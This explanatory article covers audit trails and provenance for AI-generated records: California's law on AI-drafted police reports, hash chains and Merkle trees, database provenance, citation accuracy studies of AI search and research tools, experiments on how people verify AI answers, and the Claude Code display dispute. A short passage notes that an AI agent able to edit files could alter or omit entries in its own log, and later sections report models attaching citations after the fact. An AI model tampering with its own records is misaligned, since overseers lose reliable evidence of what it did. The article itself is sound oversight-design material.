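California's Senate Bill 524, signed in October 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, applies whenever police use AI to write all or part of an official report. Under the law, now section 13663 of the California Penal Code, the report must name the program and state prominently that AI helped to write it, and the officer must sign to verify the facts. The agency must keep the first draft and an audit trail for as long as it keeps the report. The audit trail must identify who used the AI and any footage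 the AI drew on. A draft does not count as the officer's statement, which addresses the concern that defence lawyers would treat a model's mistake as the officer's own words.

The original bill (California Legislature, 2025) would have required the software to retain every change to the report and identify who made it, but the Assembly narrowed the bill before passing it. PORAC, a police lobbying group, told KVPR that keeping every version would have burdened short-staffed forces and created broad liability (*New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI*, 2025).

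Axon then added a feature for storing original drafts, which it had scheduled for December 2025. The March edition of Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the feature and attributes it to new legislation. The comparison below assumes that a department has turned the feature on.

| Record | Bill as introduced | Law as passed | Draft One |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI draft | Keep | Keep | Saved |
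| Later edits | Keep | No requirement | Not saved |
| Name of the person who used the AI | Keep | Keep | Saved |
| Name of anyone who edited | Keep | No requirement | Only the officer who signs |
| Which footage the AI used | Keep | Keep | Saved |

The draft-saving feature is off by default so that it doesn't store drafts before a department has updated its retention policies. This was still the default in Axon's May 2026 guide. A California department that uses Draft One and never changes the setting would break the law unless it saves the drafts some other way. A second setting deletes each draft along with the evidence behind it. Axon warns departments not to turn this on if they must keep reports longer than footage.

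Even a department that complies may lack some of the records needed to check a report. The law requires the audit trail to identify the footage, but the section does not require the department to keep that footage, so the trail could point to a deleted file. The section also requires the name of the program but not the version of the model or its instructions. Officers can dictate or type extra details before Draft One writes the draft, and Axon's logs show that an officer did this but not the details themselves. If the stored draft mentions a threatening gesture that is not in the transcript, a reader can't tell whether the model invented it or the officer supplied it.

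Departments have responded in different ways. Fresno's police told KVPR that they already had the disclosure and audit trail and were working with their vendor on how to store first drafts. The San Diego Police Department (2025) told its members not to use any AI program it had not approved. EFF considers California's requirement to keep the first draft a step beyond Utah's law, which requires a disclaimer and a signed accuracy check.

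### Detecting later changes

People need some assurance that nobody has altered an organisation's records. Append-only software helps, but an administrator with access to the disk can usually get around it. A tamper-evident log is a record store that makes alterations detectable but does not prevent them.

These logs rely on hash functions. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different hash. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash as the first.

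A hash chain links each record to everything before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash after record number i, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. For one medical visit the chain might run as follows:

- h(1) = H(h(0), visit transcript)
- h(2) = H(h(1), draft note)
- h(3) = H(h(2), signed note)

Suppose the transcript shows that doctor and patient agreed to stop tacrolimus, and someone later changes it to match the mistaken note. Hashing the altered transcript no longer produces h(1). Since h(2) was computed using h(1), and h(3) using h(2), those hashes no longer match either.

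Someone who controls the whole log can hide a change by recalculating every hash from the altered record onwards, which takes a computer very little time. The chain is therefore only useful if someone else holds a recent hash. A hospital could send its latest hash to an outside auditor every night. The auditor would receive 64 characters, learn nothing about any patient, and could detect a change to any record added before the hash was sent. Records added since the last hash was sent would remain unprotected, so a hospital that sent one a year would gain little.

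Checking a single record against a chain is slow, because the checker has to recalculate every later step. With a million records, that could mean a million hashes. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, solves this by combining hashes in pairs. With four records, the software first hashes each one to get a, b, c and d. It then calculates H(a, b) and H(c, d), and combines those two into a single hash, the root:

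root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

To prove that the third record belongs to the set, the hospital supplies the record together with d and H(a, b). The checker hashes the record to get c, combines it with d, combines the result with H(a, b), and compares the answer with the root that the auditor holds. A set of four records therefore requires two supplied hashes. Each further hash doubles the number of records the tree can cover, so 20 hashes are enough for a million records (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). With SHA-256, those 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

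This suits medical and police records because the proof reveals no other person's file. The software should add a random value to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess a short entry such as "no masses found", hash the guess and see whether the hashes match.

A tamper-evident log can also allow deletion. If the log stores a hash of each transcript instead of the transcript itself, a hospital can delete the text after 90 days without breaking the chain. The remaining hash shows that a transcript existed and can confirm that a patient's copy is genuine, but it can't restore the text if every copy is gone.

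### Who controls the recorder

A hash can show that a record has not changed since it was hashed, but not that the record was accurate to begin with. If an employer wrongly told the Australian tax office that a student had worked all year, a hash chain would have preserved the wrong dates. In Heber City, it would have preserved a transcript that included dialogue from a film.

A hash chain can't show that the record is complete. If an officer never switches on the camera, or a program leaves an event out of its log, the chain will still verify. An organisation could also keep two logs and show different ones to different inspectors. Inspectors can detect this by comparing the root hashes they received, or the organisation can publish the root hash where everyone sees the same one.

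The system under scrutiny should not control the recorder. A program that writes its own log can omit or misstate something before the log is hashed, even where the law requires a log, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. An AI agent with permission to edit files can edit its own log if the log is one of those files.

Companies can have a similar conflict of interest. Axon may supply the camera, the transcription, the draft, the storage and the audit trail for the same incident, and sometimes the Taser the officer fired. Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2026) argued in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* that such companies could train their AI to hide the use of their products or make the products look good. This argument is about incentives and doesn't depend on any company having done so yet, but it suggests that a police department should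 keep its own copy of the footage and the first draft.

In practice, separating the two means a different component captures the input before the model receives it, and the model can add to the log but cannot change or delete entries. Different people should hold the passwords. For example, a hospital could hash the audio on its own equipment before sending it to the scribe vendor, and give the hash to an auditor who works for neither the hospital nor the vendor.

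## Linking each result to the records behind it

A provenance link is a stored connection from a result, or from one statement in it, to the exact records it came from. Without such links, a doctor checking one sentence in a note might have to listen to the whole visit to find the right ten seconds, even if the hospital keeps every recording. Software can create exact links for anything it computes by fixed rules, such as an alert or a total, but links for text that a language model writes are much less reliable.

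### Where, why and how

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguished two kinds of provenance for database results. Where-provenance identifies the cell a value came from, and why-provenance identifies each set of records that is enough to produce the result. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) added how-provenance, which also shows how the software combined the records.

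Suppose a welfare office's software raises a fraud alert when someone on benefits seems to have a job. Payroll records give a name and an address but no benefit number, so the software matches each one to an address register to find out which recipient it belongs to. It has these records:

| Label | Type | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | Payroll | A bakery paid A. Visser of 12 Havenstraat in March |
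| p2 | Payroll | A café paid A. Visser of 12 Havenstraat in March |
| a | Address | A. Visser of 12 Havenstraat is recipient 4471 |

The software produces the alert "Recipient 4471 may have undeclared earnings." The where-provenance of the number 4471 is the cell in record a that contains it. The why-provenance of the alert is two sets, {p1, a} and {p2, a}, since either payroll record is enough when combined with the address. The how-provenance is an expression:

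p1·a + p2·a

The dot means the software needed both records, and the plus sign means either combination would have been enough. These expressions follow the rules of school algebra without subtraction, and mathematicians call a system with this kind of addition and multiplication a semiring.

A caseworker can see what depends on a record by replacing its label with 1 if the record is sound and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the A. Visser at 12 Havenstraat is a different person from recipient 4471. Setting a to 0 gives p1·0 + p2·0 = 0, so the alert disappears. If the only error is that the bakery entered the wrong name, setting p1 to 0 leaves p2·a, so the café's record still supports the alert. Unlike a plain list of the three records, the formula shows that a recipient who wants to dispute the alert should start with the address.

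The same expression can answer other questions when the labels take other values. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) describes a version for security clearances, in which the dot picks the stricter of two levels and the plus sign picks the less strict. If p1 is confidential, p2 is secret and a is public, the alert is confidential. A reviewer with that clearance could check it using the bakery's record without seeing the café's.

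In this example the how-provenance adds little to the why-provenance. They differ more when a rule uses one record several times. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) gives a query on a travel database where one result has the expression t1·t1 + t1·t3. The why-provenance shows that t1 is enough by itself, but not that the query used it twice.

Cheney and colleagues also show that two queries that always return the same answers can have different provenance. In the fraud example, a programmer could have the software take the name "A. Visser" from either the payroll record or the address register, and the alert would look the same. The link shows only which record the program used, so a reviewer who suspects a bad match should open both.

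Green and colleagues' method covers rules that combine existing records. It needs extending for rules that depend on a missing record, such as one that flags people who have filed no income report, because there is no record to label.

### Opening the rows behind a figure

Totals need a slightly different notation, because the amounts matter as well as the records. Amsterdamer and colleagues take a department with three salaries of 20, 10 and 15. With e1, e2 and e3 as labels for the employees' records, the total of 45 becomes:

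e1⊗20 + e2⊗10 + e3⊗15

The symbol ⊗ links each amount to its record. Setting e3 to 0 removes the third employee and gives a total of 30. Setting e1 to 2 counts the first salary twice and gives 65, so an analyst could use the expression to see the effect of a duplicate, such as the earnings that Robodebt counted twice. For 30 employees, the expression would have 30 terms, while storing the total for every possible combination of records would require over a billion totals.

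Dashboards can use the same kind of link when someone clicks on a chart. Psallidas and Wu (2018) illustrate this in *Provenance for Interactive Visualizations* with a map of delayed US flights that colours each state by its count. When someone clicks on a state, the software runs a "backward trace" from the coloured shape to the count, then to the individual flights. It can then list those flights or recount them by city. Tracing used to slow some databases down by several orders of magnitude, but Psallidas and Wu cite a system that responds in under a tenth of a second on 123.5 million rows.

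Commercial dashboards offer simpler versions. In Power BI, Microsoft's dashboard software, a user can right-click a point on a chart to see the data behind it as a table. The 2024 version of Microsoft's *Show the data used to create a Power BI visual* lists several exceptions. The option is unavailable for a data point if the chart shows a "measure", a value that Power BI calculates with a formula. Cards and KPI visuals, which typically display one headline number, have no table view either. This is unfortunate because a manager may look only at the headline number.

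Microsoft also has a feature called drillthrough, which opens a detail page filtered to whatever the user selected. Somebody has to build that page in advance. A filter is also weaker than a provenance link, because the page could include rows that the original figure left out. For example, a user who selects a count of open cases might get a page that also lists closed ones, and would have to work out why the numbers differ.

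More exact tools exist, but *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (Pintor, Costa and Moreira, 2025) reports gaps in three of them. Two older systems, Perm and GProM, could find the rows behind a result but could not show how those rows contributed to a total. ProvSQL could show this for some queries, but it worked with only one brand of database and failed on queries nested inside other queries. Pintor and colleagues built a tool that handles nested queries and works with different databases.

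Designers must also decide when to compute the links. In what Cheney and colleagues call the eager approach, software attaches labels while it calculates the result, which takes extra time and storage. In the lazy approach, the software works out the links only when somebody asks. This needs less time and storage and is easier to add to an existing system, but it fails if the source data is no longer available. The eager approach is therefore safer for decisions that people may dispute years later, although if a record has been deleted, its label can only identify which record is missing.

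### Linking to the data as it stood

A link to a live database can open records that have changed since the result was produced. The Rotterdam recipient's move out of Delfshaven, for example, reached the city's records late. If a dashboard showed 412 recipients in Delfshaven before the city recorded her move, someone who later follows the link to the current records will find 411, assuming nothing else has changed, and might wrongly conclude that the dashboard had miscounted.

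Rauber and Parsons (2025), in *Precise, Actionable Reference to Dynamic Data*, recommend a way around this that does not require a separate copy of the data for every figure. It was designed for scientific databases, but it would suit a welfare dashboard too:

1. The database keeps dated old versions of its records, as append-only storage does.
2. When the software computes a figure, it stores the query, the time and a permanent identifier for the query.
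3. It also stores a checksum of the rows the query returned, which works like the hashes in a tamper-evident log.
4. When someone opens the link, the software runs the stored query on the data as it stood at that time and compares the checksums.

The same rows in a different order can produce a different checksum, so the query should always sort them the same way. It should also avoid functions whose results can't be repeated exactly, such as random sampling.

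Rauber and Parsons also recommend letting users run the old query on current data. In the Delfshaven example, comparing the two results would identify the one recipient whose record changed. The office could then reconsider any decision that used her old address.

If the organisation has deleted some of the rows, the query may no longer return the same result. Rauber and Parsons advise keeping the page that describes the query even then, which at least lets a reader tell deleted data from a broken link.

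### Finding a source for a generated sentence

When a database adds up salaries, software can label every step. A language model produces a sentence through billions of calculations that yield no comparable labels, so developers have to build the links to the underlying records separately, usually by combining several methods.

The first is passage retrieval. Software cuts a document into passages of perhaps a few sentences each and ranks them against a query, which can be a user's question or a sentence that needs a source. BM25, a formula from the 1990s that is still a common baseline, ranks passages by the words they share with the query. Each shared word adds this much to a passage's score:

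rarity × f(k + 1) / (f + kL)

Here f is the number of times the word appears in the passage, L adjusts for length and equals 1 for a passage of average length, and k is a constant, often about 1.2. With that value of k and a passage of average length, one mention multiplies the word's rarity by 1 and two multiply it by about 1.4. Each further mention adds less, and the multiplier never exceeds 2.2. In a visit transcript with 40 passages, a common version of the formula gives a rarity of about 2.8 to a word that appears in two of them, such as "tacrolimus", and about 0.01 to a word that appears in all 40, such as "the".

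BM25 fails when the patient says "my anti-rejection pill" and the note says "tacrolimus". Many systems therefore add a second search that compares meanings, using a model that turns each passage into a list of numbers.

Next, the language model receives the top passages and writes an answer that cites them. The most useful citations connect two exact spans of text, such as characters 212 to 240 of a note and characters 4,310 to 4,402 of the transcript. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a service from Anthropic that gives the exact location in the source. A citation at the end of a paragraph is vaguer, because it might cover only the last sentence or the whole paragraph.

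Exact-quote matching adds a check that needs no AI. The developer instructs the model to copy the words it relies on, and a simple program searches the source for them, ignoring differences in spacing and capitals. If the quotation isn't there, the program rejects it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) used this kind of check on every quotation that the tools in its tests reported.

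A match proves only that the words appear in the source. For example, "continue tacrolimus" would match a transcript in which the doctor says "we can't continue tacrolimus." The link should therefore also show the surrounding sentences.

The last method is an automatic support check, in which a second model assesses whether the cited passage supports the sentence. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split AI-written answers into single factual claims and had a model compare each with the cited pages and rate it as clearly supported, supported in vaguer terms, subject to conflicting sources, contradicted or not mentioned. One answer included the claim that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to a cited page, the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. A search for shared words would probably have missed this error.

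Xu and colleagues checked 100 of the model's verdicts against human judgments, and 98 agreed. The earlier step, splitting the answers into claims, was less reliable. The model that did this missed about 17 percent of the facts in a sample, so the support check could not catch errors in those facts.

A supported claim can still be false if the source is wrong, as when an Australian employer gave the tax office the wrong dates. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that do financial work, therefore records two verdicts for each claim. The first is "grounded" if the agent's own records support the claim. The second is about whether the claim is true, and can be "verified", "unverified" or "refuted". The auditing model keeps the relevant quotations so that a person can review its verdicts.

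### Citation recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two measures that researchers still use. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. It covers every statement about the outside world, even an obvious one, and a statement without a citation counts as unsupported. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts if the statement's citations together support all of it and no single citation does.

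Suppose an AI scribe writes a note with four statements and five citations to passages in the visit transcript:

| Statement | Passages cited | Is the statement fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is stopping tacrolimus because of tremors | One about stopping the drug, one giving tremors as the reason | Yes, by the two together | 2 of 2 |
| She has no history of kidney disease | One about her diet | No | 0 of 1 |
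| She will have a blood test next week | One arranging the test, one about blood pressure | Yes, by the first | 1 of 2 |
| She will return in three months | None | No | None to count |

Citations fully support two of the four statements, so recall is 50 percent. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60 percent. A doctor checking this note would have to search the transcript for the kidney history and the return visit, and would waste some time on the passages about diet and blood pressure.

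Citation recall and precision work best together. A system could raise its recall by citing every passage after every sentence, but its precision would drop sharply because most of those citations would be irrelevant. Neither measure accounts for how long a citation takes to check. A citation to an entire 40-page file can count as fully supporting a statement, even though the reader still has to find the relevant line.

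### How often citations hold up

Liu and colleagues had people check the citations of four AI search engines in early 2023. On average, 51.5 percent of sentences were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5 percent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Responses that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspected this was because some systems copied closely from web pages, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant.

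The products have changed a lot since then, but the problem remains. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results, on about 3,600 health questions in September 2026. An automatic check found that the cited pages supported 47.1 percent of the cited statements it could score. The check was stricter than people, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7 percent, with an uncertainty range of about 45 to 69 percent. One overview told a parent whose child had bumped their head to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages advised this.

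Another 20.8 percent of all statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation. These would count as failures under citation recall. If they are added to the statements the checker could score, the supported share falls to about 40 percent.

Xu and colleagues got a much better result for the same product in March and April 2026, when only 11.0 percent of 98,020 claims lacked support. Much of the difference probably comes from the tests. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, about half of them on sport, while the health questions were long and often complicated. Xu and colleagues' test was also easier to pass, since it compared each claim with every page cited anywhere in the overview. Agnoli and colleagues used only the pages attached to each statement, so their figure is closer to what a reader would find by clicking the citation beside a sentence.

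Longer AI-written research reports have similar problems. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of links worked and more than 80 percent led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the facts in the sentence that cited it only 39 to 77 percent of the time, depending on the model. A reader who clicks on a link and skims the page would therefore miss many of the errors.

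Models cited sources less accurately when they did more research. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150, the share of accurate citations fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine. The scores may be somewhat harsh, because the test applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the citation was not meant to cover.

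Other tests give quite different numbers. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports citation accuracy of 40 to 80 percent across AI search and research tools. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark on which accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search.

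The same paper describes DRACO, a set of 100 tasks based on real requests to the search company Perplexity. The tasks span ten fields, including medicine and law, and the scoring penalises errors most heavily in those two. The best system scored 65 percent for citation quality across all fields. That score is only indirect evidence about specialist legal tools, which search collections of cases and statutes instead of the open web. A lawyer still has good reason to open each case before relying on it.

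These figures vary too much to give a general error rate for AI citations. An organisation using a tool would learn more by checking a sample of citations from its own files.

### When the citation came after the sentence

A cited source can support a sentence even if the model didn't use that source to write it. A system may write an answer first and then search for pages that agree with it. Even when a model is given the passages, it may write from what it learned in training. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites work by van Dort and Heuss (2026), who examined the internals of a model that answers from retrieved passages. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

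The health study supports the same conclusion. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's citations supported it and how accurate it was by physicians' standards. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as the rest. This may be because Google's model writes mostly from its training and finds citations afterwards, or because the sources are incomplete or out of date. The study could not distinguish between these explanations.

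How much it matters when the system found a cited record depends on what the reader wants to know. A doctor checking whether a patient agreed to stop a drug needs a passage where the patient agrees, even if the software found it after producing its answer. Someone who has been refused a benefit may want to know what caused the refusal. If the system refused them because of their poor Dutch and only then found that a payslip was missing, an accurate citation of the missing payslip would still give them a false explanation.

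An auditor can test whether the model needed a passage it cited by deleting the passage and generating the answer again. If the same sentence keeps appearing over several runs, the model probably did not need that passage. This test is weaker than setting a record's label to 0 in the algebra for database results, because the model may find the same fact in another passage or vary its wording at random.

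The citations a reader sees are also an incomplete list of what the system looked at. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a paper on how AI search tools choose brands, refers to research that distinguishes the pages a system apparently visited from those it cited. An organisation that wants to investigate an answer later should therefore store the search queries and all the passages returned, including those the model did not cite.

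### Omissions have no link

Every link of this kind starts from a sentence in the output. If the AI scribe leaves out a symptom, the reader has no sentence to click on, and the note can still score 100 percent for both recall and precision. This gap is serious because omissions are common. In the health study, 89 percent of the accuracy points the overviews lost were for missing content and 11 percent for stated errors.

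An omission can also change the meaning of an accurately cited sentence. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, focus on relationships between sources that an answer fails to disclose. For example, an answer might accurately cite a favourable review of a medical device without mentioning that the manufacturer paid for the review. They propose auditing rules under which the auditor leaves the question open if there isn't enough evidence, rather than assuming that the source is independent.

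Following the links in the other direction can help. Software can highlight every passage in the transcript that no sentence in the note cites, and a doctor could then scan those passages for anything important. Most of them will be greetings and small talk, so this takes much longer than checking a citation. If a summary is 4 percent as long as the original, like those of the company filings, nearly all of the original may be highlighted.

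Linking a result to its records can't show users information that never reached the system. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for checking AI answers about food science against a database of facts from research papers. In one example, a user asked why spinach is good for gout. The software looked up gout but did not recognise spinach as a search term. A user could notice this omission in the list of search terms because they had typed the word themselves. But they had no way to discover a missing fact if it was absent from the search results and they didn't already know it.

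## Showing the source beside the result

A provenance link is only useful if someone follows it, and whether they do depends partly on how the screen presents the source. A doctor can check a sentence in a note within seconds if the relevant lines of the visit transcript appear beside it, but will probably check fewer sentences if that means opening another program and searching the transcript. Designers can show the whole record, pick out a few passages, or have an AI model explain why the result is right. This choice affects both how fast people work and which mistakes they make.

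### Full text, passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, compared these three options in an experiment with 162 members of the US public. An AI model had extracted information from three online articles about threatened animals. It answered five questions about each article: where the study took place, what digital technology the scientists used, what threatened the animal, what the main finding was, and what the article recommended. Participants marked each of the 15 answers as correct or incorrect.

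The model's answers were all accurate, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones and mixed them in until 30 percent of the answers were wrong on average. In the capercaillie article, for example, giving predators other food cut the share of nests they raided from 53 to 22 percent. The wrong answer kept the feeding scheme but changed the results to a 35 percent rise in breeding success and a 70 percent drop in predator sightings.

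Each participant had one way to check the answers. One group of 54 got the whole article as a searchable PDF. Another got the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, as ranked by the BM25 formula. The third got a short explanation from an AI model instructed to justify the answer. Sometimes the model instead explained why a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations. They told this group that a different AI would check each answer, although the same model had written both the answers and the explanations.

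| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers people accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |

The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, and all three groups were about equally confident. The explanation cut the time nearly in half, but people who read explanations accepted too many answers. About 70 percent of the answers were right, so a perfect checker would have accepted about 70 percent, and these readers accepted far more.

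### How similar accuracy hid different mistakes

The published averages are enough to estimate how many wrong answers each group accepted. Let w be the share of wrong answers that people accepted and r the share of right answers that they accepted. If 30 percent of the answers were wrong, then:

acceptance = 0.7r + 0.3w

accuracy = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − w)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes r and leaves 0.6w − 0.3, so:

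w = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

For the explanation group this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 60 percent. The same calculation gives about 26 percent for the full article and 19 percent for the passages. These estimates are based on the averages and assume that exactly 30 percent of the answers each group judged were wrong. Irons and colleagues analysed the wrong answers separately and found that the explanation group caught significantly fewer of them.

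For every 100 answers, 70 of them right and 30 wrong, the estimates work out as follows:

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Total mistakes | 14 | 17 | 19 |

The totals are similar because the groups made opposite mistakes, with people who had passages being too suspicious and people who had explanations being too trusting. Being too trusting is worse in most settings where access to data matters. A wrong dose that a doctor accepts stays in the patient's record, which is worse than the minute lost looking up a sentence that turns out to be correct.

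Overall accuracy would be even more misleading with a better AI system. If only 5 percent of the answers were wrong and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, about 95 percent of the explanation group's judgments would be correct, compared with 90 percent for the full article and 84 percent for the passages. But the explanation group would still accept about 60 percent of the errors. An organisation that chose a screen by overall accuracy would therefore pick the one on which people catch the fewest mistakes.

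To account for how much damage the explanations did, Irons and colleagues point to the distinction between gathering information and selecting a decision. The passages only did some of the reader's searching, whereas the explanations also recommended an answer. People who read the explanations rated their trust in the AI that had produced the answers at 5.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups. Yet they trusted the explanations themselves no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages. The researchers suggest a cycle in which people who accept most answers conclude that the AI is accurate and then check it less carefully. That seems plausible, but the experiment can't show which came first.

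The result is about one kind of explanation, from a model told to argue for the answer. An explanation that set out the case for and against might do better, and Irons and colleagues cite earlier work in which such explanations reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. The participants also had no stake in the data, and a professional who has to answer for a dataset might be harder to persuade.

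### Answers that draw on the whole document

The results also depended on the type of answer. For the location and the technology, which a reader can confirm from a single phrase, accuracy was about the same in all three groups. The other three questions called for a list or a summary, and on those, readers with the full article were significantly more accurate than readers with the explanations. They were also more accurate than readers with the passages, but that difference could have been chance.

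One of the correct answers shows why a few paragraphs may not be enough. It listed pine martens and other predators, changes in spring weather, and the resulting loss of eggs and chicks as threats to the capercaillie. If the three paragraphs cover the predators but not the weather, the reader needs the full article to tell whether the model invented the claim about the weather or the software left out the paragraph that supports it.

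People with passages accepted fewer of these longer answers than people with the full article did. Irons and colleagues suspect, but could not show, that participants rejected answers they could not confirm. That would also explain the 11 right answers in 100 that this group rejected, by the estimate above. A button that opened the article might have prevented some of those rejections, but the experiment did not include one. By contrast, people with explanations accepted more of the long answers, perhaps because the answers were hard to check.

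Irons and colleagues' analysis of the different types of answer was exploratory, so this finding needs to be replicated. But it agrees with an earlier study they cite, in which people who worked from extracts were faster but missed more of the key information.

### Whether people open the evidence

Irons and colleagues excluded participants who did not use the material they were given, so their results show what happens when people look at it but are little evidence of how often people do so when nobody requires it.

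Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) recorded this in *Show me the evidence*. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims each from fact-checking websites. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating the energy that went into building it. The screen showed an AI model's verdict, which was wrong for half the claims, and the model's certainty as a percentage. Clicking on either of two boxes below revealed a document the model had used. Participants had five minutes to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

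Two of the three groups also saw a written explanation, either of the verdict or of why the model was more or less certain. For the windmill claim, the explanation of the verdict quoted one of the documents, which said that the claim came from a misquoted passage and that a turbine on a good site could take three years or less to generate as much energy as was used to build it.

Overall, 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and three people opened neither. In the group without an explanation, 83 percent opened everything, compared with 55 to 57 percent in the groups with one. An explanation evidently made some people feel they had seen enough.

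In this experiment, though, explanations did not lead people to accept more errors. Participants used the AI's wrong verdicts 36 percent of the time without an explanation, 39 percent with an explanation of the verdict and 32 percent with an explanation of the certainty, differences that were not significant. This seems to conflict with the findings of Irons and colleagues, whose explanation group could not open the article. Participants in Warren's study could compare the explanation with its source, and several wrote that mismatches between the two had made them more cautious. The explanations also quoted particular passages, so readers knew what to look for. This suggests that explanations are much safer when they guide readers to the evidence than when they replace it.

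The percentages from the two experiments can't be compared directly. Participants in Warren's study could choose "do more research" without penalty, and they did so for about a quarter of the correct verdicts too. They still used more than a third of the wrong verdicts, even though the evidence was a click away. Some people miss the contradiction even after looking at the evidence.

### Why so few people click on links

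Sixty-four percent is high compared with how often people check evidence on another website. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people clicked an AI system's source links only 10 to 28 percent of the time, and about 7 percent of the time for some health questions. The gap is larger than it looks because those studies counted a click on any source, while the 64 percent opened every document for every claim.

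Convenience is an obvious reason. In the new experiment the document appeared in the same window, so nobody had to wait for a page to load or search it for the relevant part. Warren and colleagues also suggest that explanations referring to the evidence may have encouraged people to open it. That can't be the main reason, since the group without explanations opened it the most.

Raising the stakes of a topic doesn't seem to be enough to make people check, since the health questions had some of the highest stakes and the lowest click rate. This weakens another possible explanation, that people take fact-checking more seriously than ordinary questions because the stakes are higher.

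The task itself probably explains more. In the earlier studies, people wanted an answer and the links were optional. In the new experiment, participants had to decide whether to rely on an AI system, and opening the documents was the natural way to do that. The first version of the experiment drew people to the evidence even more strongly. The researchers asked whether each claim was true and set no time limit, and in three trial sessions people read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a time limit to get people to consider the AI's output at all.

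No study cited here changed only the position of the evidence, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the layout. Much real work is closer to the earlier studies. A doctor with a full waiting room wants a finished note, and judging the scribe is secondary at best. Putting the transcript beside the note should help, but a hospital shouldn't expect two-thirds of its doctors to read the whole transcript.

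### Claude Code and "Read 3 files"

In February 2026, programmers argued over Anthropic's decision to move detail out of view in Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and edits software, usually in a terminal (a text-only window). Claude Code used to list the files it opened and the terms it searched for as it worked. Anthropic replaced these with lines such as "Read 3 files" and "Searched for 1 pattern", which users could expand by pressing Ctrl+O. Anthropic (2026) was already describing changes to the collapsed lines in its release notes on 27 January.

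Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, gave the company's reasons on Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. Early versions could run unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, but the current one might work for hours or days. The resulting output could overwhelm people, particularly in terminals that are small or slow to redraw. Anthropic wanted to show the most relevant information first and let users open the rest. Its staff had tried the new display for over a month, and Cherny said most users preferred it, though he gave no figures.

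Many of the developers who replied had been using the file names to catch mistakes early. One, a chief technology officer, explained that in a large company's code, files containing the word "payment" may belong to different parts of the business. He wanted to see in the first few seconds that the agent was looking in the right place before turning to something else. Another said that seeing the names had often let him interrupt and add context, which saved money as well as time.

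The count was no substitute, because the line was the same whether the agent had opened the right files or the wrong ones. A user replying to a further comment by bcherny asked what anyone could do with the knowledge that the agent had read two files.

The strongest objection came from someone who uses a screen reader, software that reads text aloud. Replying to Boris Cherny, the user explained that sighted people can skim a long log, but a listener has to hear every line in order. The short display gave no useful information, and the detailed one, called verbose mode, added the agent's reasoning and whole files. The old list of names had been usable because its level of detail fell between the two.

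Cherny accepted that Anthropic had "missed the mark" for some users. The company changed verbose mode to show the file names and search terms, leaving the rest behind Ctrl+O. This was roughly what people had asked for, but the name "verbose" suggested much fuller output, and several kept demanding a feature they already had. The change also caused a problem for one developer, whose scripts relied on the old, fuller output for their logs. Cherny agreed that the team should probably have renamed the mode.

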